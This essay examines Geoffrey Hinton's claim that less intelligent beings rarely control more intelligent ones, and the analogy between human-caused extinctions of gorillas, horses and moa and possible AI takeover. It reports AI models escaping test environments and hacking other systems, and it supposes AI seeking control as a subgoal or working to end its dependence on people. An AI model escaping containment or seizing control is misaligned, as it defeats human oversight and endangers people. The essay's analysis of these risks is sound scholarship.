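# Can the less intelligent control the more intelligent? Hinton's remark and the analogy with species extinction

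## The remark and the argument it carries

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) builds on his work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and won a Nobel Prize in Physics the next year. Since 2015 he has said, in several wordings, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. A related argument is that humans drove other species extinct because human goals conflicted with the animals' survival, seldom out of hatred, and that a more intelligent AI could do the same to us. People often combine the two arguments into a short case for fearing superintelligence (a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual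 work), but they are distinct and need different evidence.

The remark and the argument both have forerunners. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, argued in an 1863 newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving faster than people and would one day be to us what we are to the horse and the dog. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass our abilities and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

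### How the wording changed

The phrase about a track record comes from *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a magazine profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As a meeting at the Royal Society in London broke up, Khatchadourian asked Hinton, who had given the keynote, whether he thought anyone could control an AI. Hinton likened this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". Another scientist called everyone to drinks before he could say more, so the published remark includes no list of cases. Hinton also thought the matter was remote, having said minutes earlier that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070".

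The next well-known versions date from the week in May 2023 when Hinton left Google. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, met him on the Monday the news broke. Hinton asked for cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, and Lazarus offered none. Hinton then dismissed Covid, which harms us but is "not in charge", and named mother and baby as "the only example I know". A day later he told CNN that there were "very few examples", and Korn, in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*, does not record him naming any. On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 he said that there were very few examples and that mother and baby was "about the only example I know of". According to Common Dreams' report of that interview, *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations to Stop Technology From Wiping Out*, he also raised his estimate of the chance that AI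 causes human extinction within three decades from 10% to between 10% and 20%.

The dates do not suggest that Hinton's count shrank from a few examples to one. He had already mentioned the exception in 2015, he said "only" a day before he said "very few", and he returned to the looser form in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there are "not many examples in nature". His list probably never changed, and he gave more or less of it as the occasion allowed.

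Hinton's use of the exception did change. By August 2025 he was calling it "the only model we have" and urging developers to copy it, according to Fortune (2025), and that December he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. The size of the gap he describes changed too. In a 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked for examples of a "much smarter thing" under the control of a "much less smart thing". Kantrowitz answered "Zero", though Hinton himself counts one. *Hinton吹哨了*, a Chinese account by 听雨 (2026) of what appears to be the same conversation, adds a further qualifier in paraphrase: nature and history offer almost no case of a duller being controlling a cleverer one for long. Each qualifier makes the claim easier to defend by ruling out possible counterexamples, but also leaves fewer cases from which to generalise.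 "Much" excludes a subordinate who is slightly cleverer than the boss, and "for long" excludes a brief success.

Hinton has also changed his timeline. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he thought it much more than possible that within the next decade AI systems would be able to do almost any intellectual task far better than people, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).

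From August to November 2026, Hinton relied less on the record of who has controlled whom and more on reasons why control should fail. In August he spoke at an industry conference in Las Vegas, a month after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. Egan, in *Godfather of AI*, quotes him as doubting that people could keep control by "just outthinking them". In the Toronto lecture he compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and added that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. According to Field, he also said there that the central difficulty is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. This last point is about goals, so the record of who has controlled whom is not evidence for or against it.

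Some people in the industry reject the argument entirely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in a Guardian interview of 13 October, cited in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), that he was predicting nothing specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This is a fair account of what such a number is for, but it doesn't explain where the number comes from. Neither 10% to 20% nor any other figure can be calculated from one exception without a count of the other cases.

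### Intelligence, control, conflict and hostility

Both arguments depend on words that people use loosely in everyday speech. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situations by learning, predicting and planning. It comes in degrees, and one party can be better than another at this in most situations but worse in some.

A controls B when A can decide what B does, and correct or stop it, even when B's goals differ from A's, which is the hardest condition to meet. If B already wants whatever A asks for, B will comply either way, so nobody can tell whether A has control until the two want different things.

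Goal conflict occurs when one party's pursuit of its aims damages another's, whether or not either intends harm. Hostility is wanting another's harm or removal for its own sake. Hinton gave an example of goal conflict without hostility in a September 2026 interview with the *Atlantic*, which Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and a moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. Hinton says the system has come to "want" us gone, but it removes people as a means to something else. He added that a "really smart" AI would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. In this example, then, extra intelligence reduces the danger of a misread instruction, but it does not protect against a system that understands us perfectly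 well and is pursuing something else. Hinton described that second danger in November, when he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there is a real problem if an AI "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted".

Harm and control can each occur without the other. A driver who knocks down a pedestrian harms him without controlling what he does, and a good teacher controls a class without harming anyone. Even the power to kill gives only part of control. It lets A stop B, but A can set or correct what B does only if B understands the threat and gives in to it. People on both sides of the debate make mistakes when they forget this. One side cites creatures that make humans ill as if they controlled us. The other treats every extinct animal as a failed attempt at control, although the animals weren't trying to control anyone.

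Being controlled is also different from going extinct. According to ABC Color, Hinton said at Starmus that we think we are more intelligent than chickens and so give them no rights. Chickens live almost entirely under human control, and people kill billions of them, though hardly anyone bears them ill will. Yet the species is in no danger of extinction.

Hinton's own figures allow for the same distinction. Suppose that superintelligence arrives, that people will "probably" lose control of it, meaning a chance above one half, and that his upper figure of 20% for extinction applies in that case. If extinction happens only after people lose control, then humanity has at least a 60% chance of surviving the loss of control. He may not accept all of those suppositions, but anyone who thinks loss of control is likely and extinction fairly unlikely has to accept that humanity would often survive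 losing control.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The first argument is an induction, that is, an inference from past cases to a new one:

1. In past cases where two parties clearly differed in intelligence, the less intelligent party rarely controlled the more intelligent one.
2. Those cases resemble the coming one closely enough, in whatever decides who controls whom, to serve as a sample for it.
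3. A superintelligence would be clearly more intelligent than the people trying to control it.
4. Therefore people will probably not control a superintelligence.

Premise 3 looks safe because it nearly follows from the definition, but Hinton defines the word more loosely. In the Guardian interview, which Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* also reports, he said it "means smarter than people". A system could be only slightly smarter than people, and then the cases that "much smarter" excludes would become relevant again.

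A more awkward problem for premise 1 is that Hinton asks only for successes, while a track record also includes the number of attempts. Ants, for example, have never tried to govern people, so they don't count as a failure. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the number of attempts matters. Given k successes in n past trials and no other information, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (k + 1)/(n + 2). With the baby as the only success, the estimate is 2/102 (about 2%) for a hundred attempts, 2/12 (about 17%) for ten, and 2/3 if the baby's is the only serious attempt so far. These shouldn't be taken as real estimates, because the rule assumes trials of the same kind and these cases are very different. But they show that a single known example is compatible with almost any conclusion unless we also know how many attempts there were.

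A defender of Hinton can answer that a creature too dull to form a plan to control us is the clearest case of the less intelligent being unable to control the more intelligent. That seems right for ants, but it is doubtful that it applies to people, who have formed such a plan and are building the system they hope to control. So the dispute is over premise 2.

The second argument is an analogy:

1. Their intelligence gave human beings the power to reshape the world in which other animals lived.
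2. With that power they destroyed many species, mostly because human aims conflicted with the animals' survival and seldom out of hostility.
3. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage of power over people.
4. Some of its goals would conflict with human survival, and concern for people would not hold it back.
5. Therefore it could destroy us without malice.

This conclusion is weaker ("could" rather than "probably") but far graver. The extinctions can support premise 2 and show that indifference is enough to wipe out a species. They cannot show what an AI will want, so premise 4 has to come from the study of alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that agree with what people want. Hinton's evidence for premise 4 is his claim, in Ma's report, that the main concern of present systems "is to achieve whatever goal you give them", and not our well-being.

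Neither argument establishes the other. Even if the induction succeeds and people lose control, it doesn't follow that they will be destroyed unless the system's goals also conflict with theirs. Hinton describes a case where the goals mostly would not conflict, in which a "very benevolent" superintelligence takes control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done". The analogy, if it succeeds, still would not show that people cannot control a superintelligence, because the extinct animals never tried to control us. Destruction also does not require loss of control. Hinton worries about rulers who would give an AI murderous goals, and an AI that carried out such orders would be under somebody's control throughout.

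The two arguments can combine. A goal conflict does the least damage when the threatened party can correct or stop the other, and if the induction is sound, that remedy is unavailable. A system may also seek control as an instrumental subgoal, because control helps with almost any goal. In that case, the goal conflict would itself tend to cause the loss of control.

### What makes an analogy strong

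Paul Bartha, in the entry on analogy in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes the usual form of such arguments. A source we know fairly well shares certain features with a target we want to learn about, and we infer that the target plausibly has some further feature of the source. Bartha also lists common rules of thumb for judging the inference. Similarities relevant to the conclusion strengthen it, and relevant differences weaken it, as does ignorance of either the source or the target. A modest conclusion needs less support than a bold one. Causal connections count for more than surface resemblance, and several analogies supporting the same conclusion are better than one.

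Relevance does most of the work in that list. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse held that, within the source, the shared features should have a causal link to the feature that we project onto the target. Applied to extinction, this means asking whether the gap in intelligence is what destroyed the animals. If numbers, weapons or knowledge handed down over many generations did it, then a gap in intelligence alone licenses less than the argument supposes. (It may still license a good deal, if intelligence is what produced the weapons.)

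A disanalogy, a difference that weakens the inference, has to pass the same test. The obvious one is that people train AI systems and can test them and switch them off, whereas animals did not make us. This weakens the analogy only if making a thing gives the maker some lasting control over it. Other differences strengthen the inference. Human abilities grew over a very long time, while AI abilities have been growing from one year to the next, so the gap in intelligence between AI and people could become wider than the gap in any case we can compare it with.

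The choice of cases is also biased, because a search for animals that humans wiped out will find plenty of them but miss the species that went on living beside us. Nor are the extinctions independent analogies. Humans were the more intelligent party in all of them, so a hundred extinctions are closer to repeated results from one experiment than to a hundred separate experiments. The induction has a similar weakness, since its sample so far consists of whatever comes to mind when Hinton puts his question to an interviewer.

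### Five questions for any case

A better sample would include cases that people cite against Hinton as well as for him, and would compare them on the same three points. The first is the size of the gap in intelligence, since a narrow gap tests only the 2015 wording, and testing the more recent "much smarter" requires a wide one. The second is whether the parties' goals conflicted, since a case in which they agreed doesn't show who was in control. The third is whether one party made the other. That is true of almost no animal case, but people hope to use their position as AI's maker to control it.

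The fourth question is what means of control existed, such as force, an inherited instinct, a law or a switch. If a weaker party did keep control, people might be able to copy the means. But if the means depended on something that an AI would not share, the case offers little comfort.

The last question is whether the control lasted, and whether it did so while the gap was widening. With AI, Hinton would not count control as a success if it held for generations and then failed once, though in most fields that would be a fair success. In the Guardian interview that Constantin reports, he said that if an AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance".

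## Gorillas: a species that survives by human choice

Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas and humans belonged to the same population of apes. Today people decide whether to clear the forests where gorillas live or protect them as national parks, and the gorillas have no say. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, draws on this history in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to The Next Web's review of the book, his "gorilla problem" is whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

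People decide whether gorillas survive as a species, but they don't control wild gorillas in the full sense, since a gorilla chooses for itself where to nest and what to eat. Gorillas also don't belong in Hinton's track record, because they never tried to control us. The case is therefore relevant mainly to the argument from extinction, and it bears on Hinton's remark only through the question of how much of our power over other animals comes from intelligence.

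### What Bostrom, Russell and Ngo infer

Nick Bostrom made the comparison five years before Russell, in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014). He traced human dominance to a modest edge in general intelligence, which produced language, technology and large organised societies. The edge compounded as each generation built on the last. The fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them, and Bostrom inferred that our fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. He added that we have an advantage gorillas lacked, because we build the machine.

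Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives us power over other species, and that because we are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, we face the problem of retaining power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve your objectives whatever others want or do. He thinks engineers can solve this problem by building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

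Russell's argument does not require people to surpass apes in every mental ability. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's standard, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because we allow it. Russell's reply counters Kelly's objection but leaves open which human abilities gave us power over other animals.

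Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out the most explicit version of this argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do well at a broad range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones.) He calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, and notes that it is the same idea as Russell's gorilla problem. Ngo argues that we will build AIs much more intelligent than people, that these AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that they would then gain control of humanity's future. He claims only that there is a significant chance of this outcome if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

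Taking each claim as conditional on the ones before it, Ngo is most confident that we will build such AIs and least confident that they will pursue large-scale goals of their own. He doubts they will because people succeeded through both intelligence and a relentless, evolved drive to survive and thrive. A machine might have the intelligence without the drive, and human history would then be a poor guide to its behavior.

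The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the second species argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI, but he rightly calls it "very far from airtight logic". Bostrom's inference is the easiest to defend, because he concludes only that our fate would depend on the machine, not what the machine would do. But he still needs the premise that intelligence gave humans control over the fate of gorillas. The economist Campanella (2024) states that premise in its simplest form when he writes that humans developed much bigger brains and that this led to "effective world domination". There is a good deal of evidence on whether it happened that way.

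### Testing apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, but tested no gorillas. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, and six concerned other minds, such as learning from a demonstration or working out what somebody was trying to do.

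Herrmann and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human cleverness. If people have more general intelligence than apes, the children should outperform the apes by about the same margin on social and physical tasks. If people evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should outperform apes only on the social tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers.

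| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (others' aims and attention) | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, but each group did better on some of them. In one task, 74% of the chimpanzees managed to rake in a reward with a stick, compared with 23% of the children. Chimpanzees were also better at following a reward whose hiding place moved and at adding quantities. Children did better on four physical tasks, three of which required working out a cause before acting, such as judging from a noise where a reward lay. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this could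 also mean people have a special grasp of hidden causes in general, of which other people's intentions are one kind.

The children led in five of the six social tasks. The exception was pointing to a cup to ask for what was in it, where all three groups scored between 72% and 74%. The widest gap was in learning from a demonstration. In one test, a researcher showed how to pop open a plastic tube with food or a toy inside. The children copied her, while the apes tried to break the tube or pull the prize out with their teeth, according to Live Science's *Toddlers vs. Apes*. This scale had only three trials, but it seems to count for a third of the social total, because the total matches a plain average of the three scales. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Three trials therefore account for nearly half of the lead, although imitation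 is the skill that matters most if culture explains our success.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to all experiments of this kind. Experimenters tested the apes through bars or mesh and the children without cages. They recruited families through advertisements but used whatever captive apes were available. Unlike most of the apes, the children had grown up among people who point at things all day. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes that people had raised from infancy did about as well as the children, but the experimenters averaged their scores with those of the other apes. On this view, the social tests measure the effects of upbringing at least as much as differences between species.

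If Leavens and colleagues are right, the case for an inborn human gift for social learning is weaker and the case for culture is stronger, since an ape gains from growing up in a culture. But their objection about age leaves room for an inborn human advantage in physical reasoning. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had done most of their growing, while the children were two. Their equal scores don't show that the two species reason equally well about the physical world, because the children's brains would keep growing for years, with or without schooling.

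It is also unclear how well the battery's scores predict a species' power over others. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. Either the tests are too coarse to pick up real differences in intelligence, or those differences are smaller than people tend to assume. Either way, nobody could predict from these scores which species would end up managing the others' habitats.

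### Cumulative culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that brainpower alone does not explain human dominance over other species. He credits cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent. People copy those around them, especially the successful and the respected, and small improvements accumulate. The resulting tools and practices can work very well even though nobody who uses them understands why. Large, closely connected groups keep and add to their skills, while small or isolated groups may lose some.

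Henrich's best evidence comes from clever people who lacked the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well enough. The Yandruwandha ate the spore cases of a fern called nardoo, which contain an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but they prepared them in ways that reduced the damage. The explorers ate nardoo without following the whole procedure, and grew weaker even though they were eating their fill. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group in north-western Greenland. The survivors had the same brains as their parents but could no longer make kayaks or bows until other Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in the 1860s and taught them again.

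The timing supports the same conclusion. People with brains about as large as ours have lived in Africa for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they posed no threat to gorillas as a species. The danger came with guns, roads, mines and a large population, mostly in the last century and a half. In that period, what people knew and owned changed enormously, while the difference between human and gorilla brains hardly changed.

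But gorillas had the same 300,000 years and did not develop guns. The capacity for culture is itself a form of intelligence, at least in the sense used here, which includes achieving goals by learning. Copying a method of detoxifying food requires attention, memory and some grasp of what the teacher is trying to do, and Herrmann and colleagues note that human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the great apes. Apes do have traditions, and *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts the complaint that scientists demand stricter proof of culture from apes than from people. But it adds that few researchers who study wild apes doubt that humans are the most culturally endowed primates.

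Some evidence suggests that the ability to learn from others and the ability to learn alone evolve together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans were more cautious and better at solving problems and controlling impulses, as one would expect if natural selection for learning from others also improves learning alone. However, the study compared only one pair of species, and they may differ for other reasons.

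The two explanations seem best treated as factors in a product. A species' abilities depend on how well its members learn from one another, multiplied by how much there is to learn and how many of them are adding to it. If the first factor is close to zero, as it is for gorillas, the others never grow, but even when it is high, they can stay low for hundreds of thousands of years. Intelligence was therefore necessary for human dominance but far from sufficient in the short run. Bostrom allows for this by saying that the advantage compounded over generations, while Campanella's sentence omits it.

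### An AI that starts with human culture

If humans became dominant mainly because of their individual intelligence, a more intelligent machine would have the same kind of advantage over us, and the comparison with gorillas would apply fairly directly.

If Henrich is right instead, a lone genius has little power over anybody, and an AI that had to discover everything for itself would be in the position of Burke and Wills. But no developer is building one like that. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, so they begin with much of what took people thousands of years to accumulate. Russell expects that any machine running general-purpose AI could draw on everything people have learned and more. We would then not have the long delay that protected gorillas.

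An AI may also be better placed than people to add to accumulated knowledge. *Limits to Learning* describes cultural evolution as ordinary learning with copying added, so what an individual has learned no longer disappears when that individual dies. People copy slowly and lose a good deal in the process, because each child has to start again. Software can be duplicated with everything it has learned, and many copies can run at once. If Henrich is right that large, well-connected groups accumulate knowledge fastest, a large number of AI copies in constant contact would be an extreme example of such a group. Ngo makes the related point that abstraction and the sharing of ideas let people progress over years or decades, while other animals have to wait for evolution.

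The cultural explanation is also somewhat reassuring. Gorillas could not read what humans knew, whereas we can still read the libraries an AI is trained on. When an AI first matches us in ability, it has no cultural lead, and it has to gain one by adding knowledge faster than we can follow. Much human skill is unwritten, such as the skill found in workshops and hospitals and in the habits of people who run power stations, and a system that learned from text would have to acquire it some other way. Culture in Henrich's sense also includes institutions such as courts and armies, which people would control at first.

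How reassuring this is depends on how quickly AI systems add to shared knowledge. If they add to it slowly enough for people to learn what they have found, people and AI systems stay roughly level, and the gorilla is a bad model for us. If they add to it much faster than people can read, people will fall behind even with full access to it. Both explanations of human dominance then lead to the same outcome, though it takes longer under the cultural one.

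### Two populations of eastern gorilla

The different fates of the two subspecies of eastern gorilla suggest two possible outcomes for people if they ended up in the gorillas' position. The mountain gorilla and Grauer's gorilla live within a few hundred kilometres of each other in and around the eastern part of the Democratic Republic of Congo. No one has suggested that either is more intelligent than the other, and both have to deal with the same humans.

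Mountain gorillas have recovered. In the Virunga volcanoes, where Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet, a 1981 count found about 250, and a survey in 2015 and 2016 found 604. A 2018 survey found another 459 in Uganda's Bwindi forest and the adjoining Sarambwe reserve in Congo, bringing the total to 1,063. That year the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the subspecies from "critically endangered" to "endangered", a rare improvement among the great apes.

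Mountain gorillas increased because people went to great trouble over individual animals, freeing them from snares and treating their chest infections. In 2011 Martha Robbins and colleagues published an analysis of four decades of records from the Virungas. Groups that were used to people, and so had guards following them every day and vets treating their injuries, grew by about 4% a year, while groups with only ordinary national park protection shrank by about 0.7% a year.

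Grauer's gorillas live almost entirely in Congolese forests where there has been war on and off since the 1990s. Surveys in the middle of that decade suggested a population of about 16,900. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues put it at 3,800 in 2016, then raised the estimate to 6,800 in 2021 after surveyors reached areas that had been too dangerous to visit. Even the higher estimate means the population fell by about 60% in one human generation. Armed groups and miners moved into the forest for gold, tin and coltan (an ore used in electronics), and they shot gorillas for food. Few of them are likely to have cared whether gorillas lived or died, so this was a conflict of goals with very little hostility, as in many earlier extinctions caused by hunting.

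The comparison is close to a natural experiment, because the gap in intelligence between people and gorillas is the same in both places but the results are opposite. The gap may explain why people make the decision, but what they decided depended on whether a government controlled the territory, whether visitors would pay to come, and what lay under the ground. However, a thousand animals in two small parks are easier to guard than several thousand across a huge forest, and there are still far more Grauer's gorillas than mountain gorillas.

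The third way people have treated gorillas, and by far the longest-lasting, is to ignore them. Most pairs of species settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and few wipe each other out, which gives some writers on AI hope. But indifference was harmless to gorillas only while people had no use for the forest and little power to change it. Once people wanted the ore, the same indifference became deadly. Gorillas could do nothing at any stage to make people treat them better. Mountain gorillas get veterinary care because of decisions people made in Kigali, Kampala and various foreign offices.

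### Affection

If the weaker party doesn't decide whether it survives, its prospects depend on the stronger party's reasons for sparing it. For gorillas, the most obvious reason is human affection. People see themselves in great apes, and films and books about mountain gorillas have raised a lot of money for them.

*Are We Their Chimps?* applies this to AI. It predicts that a capable system with access to a large enough body of knowledge will identify with humans as its precursors, somewhat as we identify with chimpanzees, and that memories it shares with people will strengthen the tie. This is somewhat plausible, because language models learn from what people have written and so have much more of us in them than we have of any ape.

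Affection protects a weaker species only if it outweighs whatever else the stronger one wants, and it has to do so in those who act on the spot. People feel as warmly about Grauer's gorillas as about mountain gorillas, insofar as they know the difference, yet the Grauer's population fell by more than half. Most of the people who felt this affection lived far away, and the people with guns had other concerns. Similarly, identifying with chimpanzees has not stopped people from clearing their forests and using them in medical experiments. It is also unclear whether an AI would feel any such affection. Human tenderness towards apes probably draws on instincts that evolved for looking after children and getting along with relatives, and an AI that has read about those instincts may not have them.

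### Usefulness, and what happened to horses

Mountain gorillas also bring in tourist income. Rwanda charges foreign visitors 1,500 dollars for a permit to spend about an hour with a gorilla group, and some of the money goes to the parks and nearby villages. A live gorilla is worth more to the country than the farmland it occupies. This protects gorillas even from people who don't care about them, so it is more reliable than affection as long as visitors keep coming.

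Horses show what can happen to a species when people no longer need it. People relied on them for transport and farming, and bred and fed them in huge numbers. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Horses were as capable as before, but tractors and lorries had become cheaper for the same work, so owners stopped breeding replacements and sold many of the animals for meat, leather and glue. They did this without ill will, and many were fond of their horses.

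Horses didn't become extinct. Their numbers in the United States later rose again, and an industry survey found between six and seven million in 2023, most of them kept for riding, sport and company. That is about a quarter of the population that work had supported. People differ from horses in that they can own land, learn another trade and vote, for as long as their laws hold. But the same economic reasoning applies to both. A stronger party that is interested only in usefulness will support a weaker one while its work is worth more than its upkeep and there is no better use for the same food and space. A cheap enough substitute can end that support even if the weaker party hasn't changed.

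### Trade, and why people don't trade with ants

Trade would give the weaker party a say in the terms, which usefulness alone would not. People who doubt that AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. But ants could do plenty of work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into a crack, and we could get almost none of it by force. Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thinks most people who make the comparison wrongly assume that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take it.

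Grace estimates what it would cost to pay an ant colony to clean. An ant eats about two milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs two kilograms, or about three dollars' worth of sugar. Meat ants might strip a small carcass of one and a half kilograms in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. At five dollars a day, the colony would charge much less than a human cleaner. Both sides would gain, but the trade never happens because we can't tell ants what we want or promise to pay them. We can't even warn them to leave the house before we put down poison. AI systems can talk to us, so Grace concludes that the comparison fails on communication, which is what rules out trade with ants.

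She is right about ants, and the correction matters, but it is limited in two ways. First, talking makes threats possible as well as bargains. We can't force ants to sweep floors, because they would not understand the order or the penalty. Conquerors and slave owners could talk to the people they ruled, and used that ability to make them work without pay. Whether the stronger party trades or coerces depends on what the weaker one can withhold or defend and on whether anything enforces property rights between them, and communication doesn't determine either of these.

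The other is price. Economists since David Ricardo have held that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided that each does the work in which its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. This principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it guarantees only that some price exists at which both do better than they would without trade. That price may be too low for the weaker party to live on. If a machine can do an hour of somebody's work for ten cents' worth of electricity, no buyer with access to the machine will pay the person more than ten cents for it. People need food, warmth and land, so they could gain from every trade and still starve unless they owned something besides their labour.

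Grace grants that AI may at some point do everything people do, but she argues that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and that people might keep a range of niche uses for a while. Critics of her post reply that human bodies are the best available equipment for very few purposes, so a system that kept us only because we were useful would eventually phase us out. They also doubt that an AI would ever be strong enough to take control yet too weak to gain from replacing us. Others answer that AI systems today depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that nobody has explained in detail how they would end that dependence.

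AI systems depend on people for repairs, and as long as they do, people have bargaining power that gorillas never had. That dependence also gives a capable system with its own goals a reason to want machines that can do the repairs, and companies already have commercial reasons to build them.

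## The moa and other large animals hunted to extinction

Moa were large, wingless birds that lived only in New Zealand. The nine species ranged from birds of about 12 kilograms to the giant moa, whose females weighed about 250. People hunted them for food, and all nine species were extinct within roughly two centuries of people's arrival. The fate of gorillas depends on decisions that people are still making, but as far as anyone can tell, nobody decided to get rid of the moa. Moa are therefore a better test than gorillas of whether a more capable species can destroy another without intending to.

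### Two centuries in New Zealand

Polynesian voyagers, the ancestors of the Māori, settled New Zealand so recently that researchers can date the moa's extinction to within a few decades. In 2014 Richard Holdaway of the University of Canterbury and colleagues estimated how many people it took to wipe out the moa. They placed the earliest signs of settlement just after the 1314 eruption of Mount Tarawera, which left a distinct layer of ash, according to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa*. Genetic data from living Māori suggested about 400 founders. The team simulated how the population grew from those founders to the roughly 100,000 Māori alive when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, then matched that growth to the evidence of when moa declined and disappeared.

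At the height of the hunting there were fewer than 1,500 people, or about one per 100 square kilometres. The Otago Daily Times' *Moa decline quicker than earlier thought* reports that moa disappeared from the eastern lowlands of the South Island within 70 or 80 years, and that the last birds probably died within a decade of 1425. Science News puts the human population at the time of the extinction at no more than 2,000, while a 2014 press release, *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population*, allows for 2,500.

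Other teams get somewhat different dates. George Perry and colleagues assessed 653 radiocarbon dates on moa remains and used the most precise. They dated the settlers' arrival from the droppings and gnawed seeds of the Pacific rats that came with them. According to Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014), they put settlement in the mid-thirteenth century and extinction most likely between 1440 and 1445. In *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* (2024), Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues ran tens of thousands of simulated settlements and kept those that best matched the archaeology. In the simulations they kept, about 500 people landed between 1233 and 1257. The extinction therefore took a little over a century on Holdaway's dates and nearly two centuries on the others. In all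 of these reconstructions, a few thousand people at most were enough to wipe out the moa.

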